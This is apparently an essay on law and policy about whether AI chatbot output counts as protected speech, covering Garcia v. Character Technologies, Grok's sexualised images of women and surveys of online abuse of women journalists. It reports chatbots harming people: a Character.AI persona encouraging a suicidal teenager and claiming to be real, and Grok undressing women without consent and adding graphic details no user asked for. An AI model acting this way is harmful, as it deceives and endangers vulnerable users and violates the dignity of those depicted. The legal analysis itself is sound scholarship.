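Iorio did not say which of the developers' choices were expressive, but some are easy to classify. A company conveys something about its views when it decides that a model should challenge conspiracy theories. Garcia's lawsuit depended heavily on decisions that convey nothing, such as not checking users' ages.

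### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

The facts come from Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. They are Garcia's allegations, which the judge had to take as true at that stage.

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, which was then rated for ages 12 and up. He talked to characters that played a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist", but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, above all Daenerys Targaryen. The conversations became romantic and sometimes sexual, and the Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful to her. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without her. He gave up basketball and spent more and more time alone in his room. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media.

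On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what she would say if he could come home right now. The character replied, "please do my sweet king". He killed himself moments later.

Garcia also sued Google and the two founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. They had built an earlier chatbot model at Google, which cited its safety and fairness policies in 2021 when it declined to release the model to the public. They left and started Character Technologies, and in August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and hired them back. Conway let the claims against Google go forward on the theories that it had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly helped the company.

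### A defence built on the listener

Character Technologies argued that the lawsuit would take away its users' right to receive the chatbots' output, not that the company itself was the speaker. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports Garcia's response that a chatbot's predictive text is not speech and that, even if it were, free speech law would not protect output this harmful.

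Garcia's lawyers also objected that the company couldn't assert its users' rights. Conway disagreed, relying on *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying her beer. Character Technologies was in a similar position, since Garcia wanted to restrict what it could supply to its customers. Law professor Eric Goldman wrote on his blog that he was puzzled about what First Amendment role this left a company that claimed to be neither the listener nor the publisher.

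Garcia was suing partly on behalf of her son's estate, so the company's defence invoked its users' rights against the estate of one of them. The order does not discuss this oddity. Other users did have something at stake, because a large damages award could change or close a service they liked, but nobody was defending Sewell's own interest in receiving the messages.

Conway then considered whether the output was speech at all. The company compared its characters, which are chatbots built on a large language model (LLM), to the computer-controlled characters in video games, and chatting with them to talking with people on social media. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, plot and dialogue, so she said the question was *how* chatbots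 resemble games or social media.

Garcia's lawyers also argued that speech requires someone who intends to express something. The company replied that this requirement comes from the test for conduct, such as displaying a flag, and does not apply to words. Conway agreed that the requirement comes from that test, but she reasoned that if conduct must be expressive before the law treats it like speech, then speech must be expressive too.

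In *Artificial Constitutionalism?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Giovana Lopes and Marco Bassini read the order as a plain application of the *Spence* test. The order seems looser than that, because Conway also cited a rule that speech can have a message even when it is unclear or open to interpretation. A chatbot company with better arguments could use that rule to support its case.

### Justice Barrett's question

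To decide whether Character.AI's output was expressive, Conway used Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett imagined a platform whose owners decide to exclude posts supporting some position and write an algorithm to find and delete them. The algorithm carries out an expressive choice that people made. Then she imagined owners who "hand the reins" to an AI tool, ask it to remove "hateful" content, and let a language model determine what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights had made an expressive choice there. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example.

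Barrett's opinion gives the order little support, because she raised the question without answering it and wrote only for herself. She was also discussing platforms that remove other people's posts, where the issue is the platform's own right to edit, whereas Character Technologies relied on its audience's rights. Corliss Lamont won his case even though the Chinese publisher of the magazine mailed to him, *Peking Review*, had no First Amendment rights, so a reader can win without a speaker who has those rights. Conway never explained in her order why the listener's claim should depend on whether a person at the company made an expressive choice. One possible reason is that readers have a right to receive only human speech, which *Peking Review* certainly contained, but she didn't say so.

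### What "not prepared to hold" decided

Conway left open whether the output was speech. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was, and the heading of that part of her order adds "at this stage". She also quoted another judge who had refused to dismiss a claim while the case was "in its infancy" and no binding authority existed. People on both sides have nonetheless treated her order as a ruling that the output is not speech. Character Technologies failed to get the lawsuit dismissed at the outset, but it could have raised the same defence again once there was evidence about how the model worked and what the company's staff had chosen.

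The court did decide that the company could assert its users' rights, and it noted in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but a district court's order does not bind them.

The order's section on products may matter more to later plaintiffs. Florida holds sellers of defective products strictly liable, regardless of what they knew or intended. Courts usually refuse to treat ideas and words as products. Conway cited a mother's unsuccessful suit against the maker of a video game that she said had inspired another player to stab her son. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by a woman who said its design had distracted the driver who hit her.

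Garcia complained about the content of the conversations, including the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide. She also complained about the design of the app, which did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it.

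The line between design and expression works well for the missing age check, because a court can order a company to ask users' ages without deciding what a chatbot may tell them. It works poorly for the characters' mannerisms, which are made of words. Conway's order mentions characters that stutter, say "Uhm" and insist that they are real people. When a novelist makes a character stutter, the stutter is part of the expression. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of" the design defects, but almost any harmful speech reaches its audience through somebody's design. A jury could therefore punish the speech by finding fault with the way it was delivered.

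Calling the chatbot a product doesn't remove the First Amendment issue. As AEI notes, the company's motion argued that courts had consistently dismissed product claims over allegedly harmful speech, even where a minor had died. The deception claim mostly avoids this problem, because a company that tells a boy he is talking to a real person has given him false information about its own service.

### A refused appeal and a settlement

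FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal before the end of the case. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supported the request, as did FIRE. According to Chinchilla's *AI and the First Amendment*, the civil liberties groups argued that developers and users both make expressive choices, and that users' creative prompts lead to text the model would not otherwise have produced.

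Conway refused to consider the outside briefs, calling them unhelpful to her decision, as Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reports. The family argued that the speech question might be important or controversial, but that answering it early would do little to advance the case. In July 2025 Conway denied an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she said the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to examine the facts Garcia alleged.

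In January 2026 the parties agreed "in principle" to a settlement covering several families, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). ABC 17 News counted four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and found no public terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, which was much of what the lawsuit had sought.

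The federal appeals court for Florida therefore never considered whether the chatbot's words were speech. As of early December 2026, no appeals court has ruled on that question for any chatbot.

### Feeds in San Jose

The closest ruling since then concerns social media. California's SB 976 requires sites with personalised feeds to keep those feeds from children unless a parent consents, and limits children to an hour a day by default. In August 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused separate requests from Meta, YouTube and TikTok to block the law as applied to them.

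*Moody* protected platforms' decisions to remove posts but left open whether feeds that simply predict what each user will like are also protected. Davila found that the companies had failed to show "at this stage of litigation" that their feeds were expressive. He reasoned that the feeds used people's watch history to guess what would interest them, and that relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities is not an expressive judgment". In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that a law can hardly protect a platform when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one. He also complains that courts have relied too heavily on Barrett's hypothetical questions, which she raised without full argument from the parties.

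Davila's ruling is preliminary and does not address chatbots, but lawyers on both sides can use it. A chatbot also makes predictions, and no employee decides that its next sentence is worth saying. On the other hand, developers train models to follow policies that people wrote, and refusing a request is closer to blocking a post than to guessing what a teenager wants to watch next. If courts extend the distinction to chatbots, a developer might keep First Amendment protection for its refusals and lose it for its answers. The analogy is limited because a feed consists of posts that people wrote, which stay protected however an algorithm ranks them.

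### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Reese Gourley, a Pennsylvania woman he injured, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen of its affiliates in August 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack (Sutton 2026: *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing OpenAI has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not excuse the company's conduct.

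OpenAI's motion to dismiss one of these suits relies at least partly on ordinary negligence law. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees, the case could end without a ruling on free speech.

If the judge reaches the free speech question, the facts are harder for OpenAI than a comparison with Garcia suggests. Sewell was the user, whereas Gourley and the widow's husband took no part in the conversations. The right to receive information at stake would be the gunman's. Other people have a real interest too, because they ask innocent questions about guns and campuses, and a novelist might ask the same questions the gunman did. But a judge would want to know whether ChatGPT gave him facts that anyone could look up or helped with a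 plan that there was reason to recognise. Speech that is part of a crime is not protected, even when a person says it.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to serve as a playbook for other plaintiffs and a list of complaints for legislators, whether or not it succeeds. On 28 September Uthmeier asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI's model development (Bonifacic (2026), *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). Who holds the speech right matters most in a case like this. OpenAI's users could object if the state took ChatGPT away, but it is difficult to claim a right to hear from a model that does not exist yet. If developers have no speech rights in their models, a company would have to fight such an order mostly on other grounds.

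### The censorship objection

Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bloomberg Law that leaving output unprotected would allow "any manner of viewpoint based restrictions" on chatbots. For example, a state could order them to recognise only two genders. This is the main objection to the critics' case, and Missouri's letters about how chatbots ranked the presidents show that the worry is realistic.

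Salib answers that output can fall outside protected speech and still get some First Amendment protection. People have an interest in listening, even to speakers without rights of their own, such as foreigners abroad. They also use AI as a tool to produce their own speech. A law that burdens listening or tools must therefore pass a test, though a milder one than strict scrutiny. One of the tests he cites comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which requires the government's interest to be unrelated to suppressing expression. A ban on chatbots criticising the governor fails that requirement because its purpose is to suppress criticism. Branum's example about gender would probably fail too.

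Users' rights therefore block the crudest censorship, even if the developer has no speech rights of its own. They are also practical to enforce because Conway's order lets a company assert them on users' behalf, and the company will know which outputs are banned even if users never find out.

The protection is weaker when a state has a respectable reason. Suppose it bars chatbots from explaining how to obtain abortion pills and says it is protecting patients from bad medical advice. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as a warning, would not work. A court that treats the law as a safety rule for a tool might require much less. Salib wants courts to be more lenient so that rules on chemical weapons survive, but he has not shown how they would still review the abortion law strictly. He says lawmakers would have "significant, but not limitless"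 discretion, which will not reassure people who distrust their state legislature.

A law that adds speech causes a different problem. If a state ordered every chatbot to mention the governor's achievements, users would receive more information, so a right to receive information is an awkward basis for their complaint. The developer who wanted to leave the achievements out has the obvious grievance. Iorio's middle position handles this better than Salib's because it lets a developer defend its own people's choices about what the model should say, without giving it a right to every sentence the model produces.

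Branum's *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (2026) raises a problem that users' rights do not solve. If the law protects human words but not machine words, someone has to tell them apart. She imagines a state that requires labels on election messages written by AI but exempts messages that a person wrote or adopted. A campaign volunteer instructs an automated agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later it posts a message he has never seen. Whether the label burdens his speech depends on whether his instruction counts as adopting the post.

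Software can't determine whether a person endorses the words in a text. OpenAI withdrew its own tool for detecting AI text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and researchers have found that such detectors wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers more often than that of native speakers. A tamper-proof record of a file's history can show that someone used an AI tool, but not whether anyone endorses the result. Branum expects governments and platforms to settle for checking that each account belongs to a real person, which doesn't show who wrote a post and takes away people's anonymity.

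She argues that courts might let a state check everyone's identity in order to filter out unprotected machine text. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring adults to prove their age before viewing sexual material online. It applied intermediate scrutiny because it saw the burden on adults as a side effect of keeping minors from material they had no right to see. A state could likewise argue that the burden of identity checks is a side effect of filtering out unprotected text.

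Branum's objection is powerful against a rule that AI output is nobody's speech, but weaker against the narrower claim that a developer has no speech right in its model's individual answers. When Garcia sued Character Technologies, it was clear that a machine had written the messages. Branum accepts that regulating a known chatbot provider's conduct does not require identifying an unknown author, and that free speech law does not excuse fraud or defective design. She would have courts ask whose rights a law burdens and whether the burden is justified. A court asking those questions in Garcia's case could order an age check without much difficulty, but would have to think much harder before letting a jury decide what a chatbot's fictional character may say.

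## The case that AI-made abuse silences speakers

A court asking Branum's question would find that a ban on fake nudes burdens the people who want to make them. But several scholars argue that this abuse stops women, including those depicted, from speaking, so restricting it could leave the public with more speech.

### Harassment as censorship

The argument that abuse silences speakers is older than generative AI. Early in 2007, anonymous posters threatened Kathy Sierra, a software developer and blogger, with rape and strangulation. They published her home address, her Social Security number and doctored photographs of her, including one with a noose beside her neck. Sierra suspended her blog, cancelled public appearances and became afraid to leave her back yard.

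In *Cyber Civil Rights* (2009), the law professor Danielle Keats Citron used Sierra's story to argue that online mobs, which mostly attack women and minorities, violate civil rights by keeping their targets from working and speaking as equals. Citron cites a 2006 study of chat rooms in which users with female names received 25 times as many malicious or sexually threatening messages as users with male names. Criminal and tort law forbid much of what the mobs do but treat it as separate injuries to individuals, while civil rights law also recognises the harm to the whole group. Her 2014 book *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace*, quoted in The Nation's *There Is No Constitutional Right to Harass Women Online*, lists self-expression among the activities that harassment takes away, along with earning a living, education and civic life.

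Citron argues that attackers who invoke free speech are suppressing other people's. When a woman closes her blog, or writes under a man's name as George Eliot did, her readers lose something too. Citron accepts that much obnoxious online talk is protected and should be. She wants the law to act against defamation, true threats, intentional infliction of emotional distress, technical sabotage and bias-motivated abuse meant to get somebody fired.

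Mary Anne Franks, another law professor, argued in *Unwilling Avatars* (2011) that online harassers force bodies on women by making sexualised versions of them that the women did not choose and can't control. She was answering enthusiasts who had praised the early internet for freeing people from their bodies. A nudification tool forces a body on a woman almost literally.

Tim Wu argues in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017) that judges built modern free speech law in the 1920s, when few people could reach the public and the state was the main threat to those who did. Now almost anyone can publish, and listeners' attention is scarce. People who want to suppress a speaker can therefore drown her out or send a mob after her. Wu cites research estimating that the Chinese government posts about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly cheerful propaganda that changes the subject.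 His American examples include Lindy West, a columnist who received rape taunts whenever she published something controversial. She wrote that the message was "we'll stop when you're gone," and she eventually quit social media.

Wu also explains why a government might prefer to let its supporters harass a critic rather than prosecute them. Arresting a critic makes news and can win the critic a larger audience, while harassment attracts much less attention.

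Julie Posetti, who co-wrote UN Women's *Tipping point*, focuses on women journalists. Posetti and Williams (2026) argue in *Nudification, 'synthetic' rape... online violence against female journalists is an escalating crisis* that when authoritarians gain power, women who criticise them are among the first to face abuse and lose their place in public life. One Indian journalist told the researchers that repeated online attacks had pushed her to resign, and that she then had so little money that she lived on rice porridge.

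Geoffrey Stone, a law professor at the University of Chicago, objects that none of this is censorship in the constitutional sense. In a reply to Wu for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he writes that people can worry about trolls only because the courts have so successfully stopped the government from jailing its critics. Wu accepts the state action rule, but proposes an exception that would let courts treat officials who direct, fund or encourage a mob as its accomplices.

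Citron's argument survives this objection because a legislature can forbid private conduct that doesn't violate the Constitution, as it does with theft. The dispute is about whether protecting targets' speech is a good enough reason to restrict other people's speech. Stone himself thinks carefully written laws against threats and mass harassment might be possible.

### From a photograph to a quieter speaker

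On 4 January 2026 somebody posted a picture on X of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, addressing parliament, and wrote in the caption that she was proposing a burqa ban. According to Prospect (2026), users replied by telling Grok, X's chatbot, to put her in a bikini, then to turn her around and bend her over, and to remove the desk.

Busch had spoken, and the users already had the photo they needed. "All a bad actor needs is a photo," Francesca Donner of The Persistent told UN Women. A politician or broadcaster can hardly keep her face off the internet, so she can't protect herself by guarding her pictures as a private person might.

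Once the fake spreads, its target may be afraid, lose work or lose credibility, which a journalist needs to earn her living. Karen Davila, the Philippine broadcaster, has seen fake videos of herself selling dubious health products and walking out of her studio. She has hired lawyers, collected evidence and sent countless letters, but new accounts have replaced the deleted ones. She said the abuse makes "you start to question your own sense of integrity".

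The target can do little about a picture that already exists, but if the attacks come when she speaks, she can reduce further attacks by speaking less or avoiding the subjects that provoke them. Rana Ayyub reasoned this way when she stayed off Twitter.

Women who have not been attacked can draw the same lesson. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) argues that because these images are easy to make, women face a constant threat that discourages them from taking part online. Donner describes journalists wondering, before they write a story, whether it will bring an attack. This is the hardest part of the argument to prove, because there is no record of the articles people decide not to write.

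AI-made abuse can silence people even if no one intends it to. Clare McGlynn, a law professor, told Marie Claire that people create and share these images "to humiliate, to silence, and to push women off public platforms". That fits some attackers, but the replies about Busch that Prospect quotes barely mention her policy, and some of the men may have wanted only the picture. If she had stopped speaking about the burqa, Swedish debate would have lost her contribution whatever their motives. Intent matters more for deciding whom to punish and whether "censorship" is the right word.

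### What generative AI changes

In 2007 someone had to doctor Sierra's photographs by hand. In 2018 Ayyub's attacker needed a suitable pornographic video and software to fit her face to it. In January 2026 a stranger could type a few words under a woman's post, and Grok would publish an altered version of her picture in the replies.

Making a fake now takes very little skill or money, and the fake can appear while people are still reading what the target said. The troll armies Wu described and the mobs Citron described also needed people. Citron wrote that the internet lets bigots combine their efforts even if too few of them live in any one town to form a group. Generative AI further reduces the number of people needed, because one user can produce as many pictures as a small mob once did.

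Greater realism does the most damage when a fake makes a false claim that people might believe, such as that a journalist endorsed a quack remedy or, in Slovakia, planned to rig an election. A fake nude can humiliate its target even if nobody believes it, and the picture of Sierra with the noose frightened her without fooling anyone.

### The Grok images

From March 2025, X let users edit images by typing requests to Grok. In December, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it added an "edit image" button to all public posts and gave the people who posted them no way to opt out. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from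 31 December to 8 January.

The most quoted estimate is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier labelled 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, or about 190 a minute. Researchers also identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies about 23,000 in total.

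The main figure comes from a random sample of 20,000 images, so sampling error could move it by only about 30,000 in either direction. The children's figure is based on far fewer images, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The classifier is a larger source of error. The Center gives it an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that really are sexualised with the share of sexualised images it catches. If nearly all its mistakes ran in one direction, the estimate could be about a tenth too high or too low, which would put the true total between 2.7 and 3.3 million.

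The Center counted as sexualized any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, in a sexual pose, or with sexual fluids. It did not examine the prompts or the original photographs. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the figure therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok made from text alone. Some of the people shown may have asked for the pictures. The estimate is not a count of fake nudes, and it does not show how many of the images were non-consensual.

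Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The Center is a campaign group and Musk's opponent in court, so independent counts are useful. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by eye. They estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or at least 41% of its images. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from the week around New Year. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those appeared to be women. That is about 43% of all the images, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found.

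Other figures differ widely. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised. According to Indicator, the AI detection company Copyleaks made a "conservative" estimate of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. This doesn't contradict the Center's 190 a minute, because Copyleaks tried to count only non-consensual images, and only in the stream it was watching.

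Bouchaud has the best evidence on consent. Of the replies in which users called on Grok, 97.5% were to somebody else's post. That figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions, and the person who posts a picture isn't always the person in it. But the most common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". The number of women whom Grok undressed without their consent is unknown but was probably very large.

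The episode is weaker evidence of an attack on women in public life. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6% of the images. About a third of those figures were political, and the ones who appeared most often included Donald Trump, Musk and several footballers. Most of the women were probably ordinary users or minor influencers who were not being punished for their political opinions. They were still taking part in a public forum when strangers used their pictures, and they could reduce the risk of it happening again by posting less. None of these studies examined whether the women did so.

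X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and on 14 January said it would stop Grok from undressing real people. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users warned it that those people had not consented. In June, *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported new research with the same result.

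### Jess Asato

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, had campaigned for a year and a half against nudification apps. On 6 January 2026 she posted that using AI to strip women without their consent was sexual assault. Users began asking Grok for images of Asato herself on about 11 January, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Grok used a television interview she had given to make a video that showed a group of men assaulting her.

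Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) describes other pictures that showed the MP, Asato, in a bikini, with a swastika or a hammer and sickle, or in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets. Asato said that X repeatedly rejected complaints about the material and removed it only after a lawyer wrote to the company.

The abuse began within days of her criticism, and some of the pictures mocked her politics or suggested that she go back to the kitchen. At least some users seem to have been retaliating, which supports the silencing argument.

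But the abuse did not silence her. She posted again on 12 January to say she had not consented. Since then she has sued, appeared on a podcast about deepfakes and, PoliticsHome reports, pressed the government to define technology-facilitated violence against women in law. The pictures may even have brought her campaign more publicity.

Asato also describes the harm mainly as a violation of privacy and dignity. "It is like somebody has digitally stripped me without my consent," she says in ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). A woman who never speaks in public could describe the same injury, and a law against these images could rest on that without the argument that they silence speakers. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on sharing real private sexual images without needing that argument.

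Still, we can't infer much about other women from her resilience. She has a salary that trolls can't take away, a parliamentary platform and lawyers. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said he supported her "100%". A freelance reporter has none of these, and women who give up tend not to sue or give interviews. Her case shows that somebody tried to punish a speaker with AI images, but we can't tell from it how often that works.

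Asato filed her claim at the High Court in London on 3 June 2026 for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Her lawyers say xAI, the company behind Grok, is responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed the chatbot. They allege that xAI gave Grok standing instructions that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and that it should "assume good intent". They also allege that Grok added details no user had requested, such as pulling up her clothing in the video.

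Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that in July she asked for an order making the company delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from producing manipulated images of her. Such an order could cover more than sexual images. If it covered every manipulated picture, it would also stop users from making satirical cartoons of a serving politician with Grok.

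The company, now called SpaceXSI, answered with a written defence dated 29 October. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It argues that reasonable viewers would understand the others to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato could not reasonably expect privacy in them. It also says it did not determine what users typed. Asato replies that the company admits rewriting users' requests to add its own graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls, yet claims to be a bystander. Tech Times UK reported in late October that the court had granted no order, and the suit is still at the written-argument stage.

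The defence has some force in privacy law because a fake picture discloses nothing true about the woman it depicts. If an English judge accepts the defence, targets of synthetic images will need another account of the injury, such as harm to dignity or loss of speech. The silencing argument would then be more important for fake images than it has been for real ones.

### Answering a fake nude

Civil libertarians usually recommend counterspeech, or answering bad speech with more speech. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". In *Alvarez*, the case about military medals, the Supreme Court's leading opinion reasoned that true speech could defeat the lie.

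Counterspeech can work against a false claim. Davila can tell her viewers that she has never sold the health product, and those who believe her are no longer deceived. This is slow and leaves the work to the victim, but it does address the deception.

A woman has no obvious way to answer a fake nude. She can say that it is fake, but by SpaceXSI's own account, everybody already knew that about most of Asato's pictures. The Jakarta Post (2026) argues that such images cause serious distress, even though viewers know they aren't real, because they are highly realistic and because of the misogyny behind them. A denial removes neither cause and may lead more people to look for the picture.

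Refusing the shame is also a kind of counterspeech. Jess Davies, a British campaigner whom Grok users also targeted after she spoke out, called the abuse a humiliation ritual meant to shame her into silence. She said she rejected the silence, but described the humiliation and loss of power as real. This kind of counterspeech requires the target to endure the harm and speak anyway.

Speech aimed at the company was more effective. X imposed restrictions within about two weeks of the first public condemnation, although several governments had opened investigations by then and probably influenced the decision. The restrictions were incomplete, so even an international outcry achieved only part of what Asato wants from the court.

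### Harsh criticism

Plenty of lawful speech makes people talk less. A politician may stop defending a policy after furious editorials, and a professor may drop a subject after students denounce her. If a state could ban whatever silences somebody, it could ban much of political argument. Officials would probably use that power first to protect themselves and their friends. Stone makes a similar prediction about laws against deliberate lies, and he thinks it would be difficult to define which harassment to forbid. He adds that people who offended their neighbours have always faced condemnation: "And, yet, we lived with it." Techdirt's *Tim Wu Is Out Of Control* warns more generally that throwing out First Amendment protections to fight technology companies would empower authoritarians.

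Wu counts left-wing crowds that shut down speakers as part of the same problem, but some of those crowds are protesters with free speech rights of their own. He also offers no precise test for telling a mob from a large number of angry readers.

Citron's approach handles the objection better because she defines the conduct by what the attacker does. A death threat is unlawful even if its target keeps speaking, and a bitter review is lawful even if the author never writes again. On this view, silencing helps justify a rule, but the rule has to name something narrower, such as a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person who did not agree to it. Such a rule would still let critics say anything they like about that person's politics.

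One item on her list, intentional infliction of emotional distress, is weak for politicians. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The Supreme Court held that a public figure could not recover damages for distress unless the publication contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Nobody had taken the parody for fact, and SpaceXSI similarly says nobody would be fooled by the pictures of Asato.

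An American court might distinguish a joke in words from a photorealistic image of a woman's body, but that distinction wouldn't apply equally to all the pictures of Asato. Giving her a swastika is a crude and unfair comment on her politics, the kind of comment *Falwell* protects. A critic could express any comment the assault video makes in some other way. A ban on non-consensual sexual images would cover the video but not the swastika, while a ban on images that users make to silence her might cover both.

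## Does online abuse drive people out of public life?

The argument that abuse silences speakers depends on the factual claim that abuse makes people censor themselves or leave public life. The evidence for self-censorship is much better than the evidence for leaving, and hardly any of the evidence for either separates AI-made abuse from older kinds.

### UN Women's survey

The most quoted figures come from UN Women's *Tipping point* survey, which ran in five languages from 27 August to 13 November 2025. It covers 641 women from 119 countries who work as journalists, activists or human rights defenders, or who write publicly about human rights. Of these, 41% said they censored themselves on social media because of online violence, and 19% said they did so at work. Nearly a quarter had experienced abuse involving AI, and 6% had been targeted with deepfakes or other manipulated images.

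These figures describe only the women who answered the survey, not women in public life generally. UN Women, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists sent it out through their own networks and through groups that work on gender equality and journalists' safety. They also used snowballing, in which participants help recruit others. UN Women calls the results "not generalizable", though it thinks many of the patterns may apply more widely. Women who have been abused online are probably more likely than their colleagues to belong to such networks, and more willing to answer 50 questions about abuse. Of the 1,588 people who gave valid responses, only 874 answered all the key questions.

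Respondents chose from a list of reactions to "the online violence I experience", and one option was "I self-censor on social media". A woman could tick it whether she had deleted one draft or given up covering a subject for good. The 41% is therefore the share of women who hold back at all, and doesn't measure how much they leave unsaid. It also can't be compared with a figure for men, because UN Women's two briefs on the survey leave out the answers of the 210 men among the 874 respondents.

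Some testimony is specific enough to make clear why people withdrew. In an account that does not involve AI, an Indian environmental journalist told UN Women that right-wing groups had branded her a traitor, thousands of WhatsApp messages had spread the accusation, and local activists had then confronted her relatives. She and her colleagues had begun "withdrawing from investigative reporting".

Of the women who had reported abuse to the police, 24% said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects.

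UN Women is less careful when it publicises these results. Its press release *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* describes a strategy to silence women that "is already having an impact", which a survey taken at one moment cannot establish. The April brief also says that a single app had reportedly generated over three million "nudified" images, but that figure is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualised images generated by Grok, not a count of fake nudes.

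### The rise among journalists since 2020

In a 2020 survey by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, 30% of women journalists said they censored themselves on social media. By 2025 the figure was 45%. UN Women reports that the difference is statistically significant, based on 714 women in 2020 and 351 in 2025.

The test shows that a rise this large would be very unlikely if both groups were random samples of the same population, but neither group was random. The test treats the groups as separate, but some women may be in both because UN Women also invited participants from 2020 who had agreed to further research.

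The surveys' questions also differ. According to Poynter (2021), women were asked in 2020 how online violence affected their "journalism practice" and their dealings with sources and audiences. In 2025 they were asked how they had reacted to it. A woman who had stopped posting about her private life might have mentioned this only in 2025.

The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence was 73% in 2020 and 75% in 2025, a difference that UN Women says is not statistically significant. So the rise in self-censorship does not come from more women experiencing abuse. The abuse may have become worse, women may have become more cautious, or the second survey may have included more women who had faced severe abuse. The share who linked online abuse to offline attacks or harassment also rose, from 20% to 42%, and the share who had gone to the police doubled. Either worse abuse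 or a sample with more severe cases would produce these increases.

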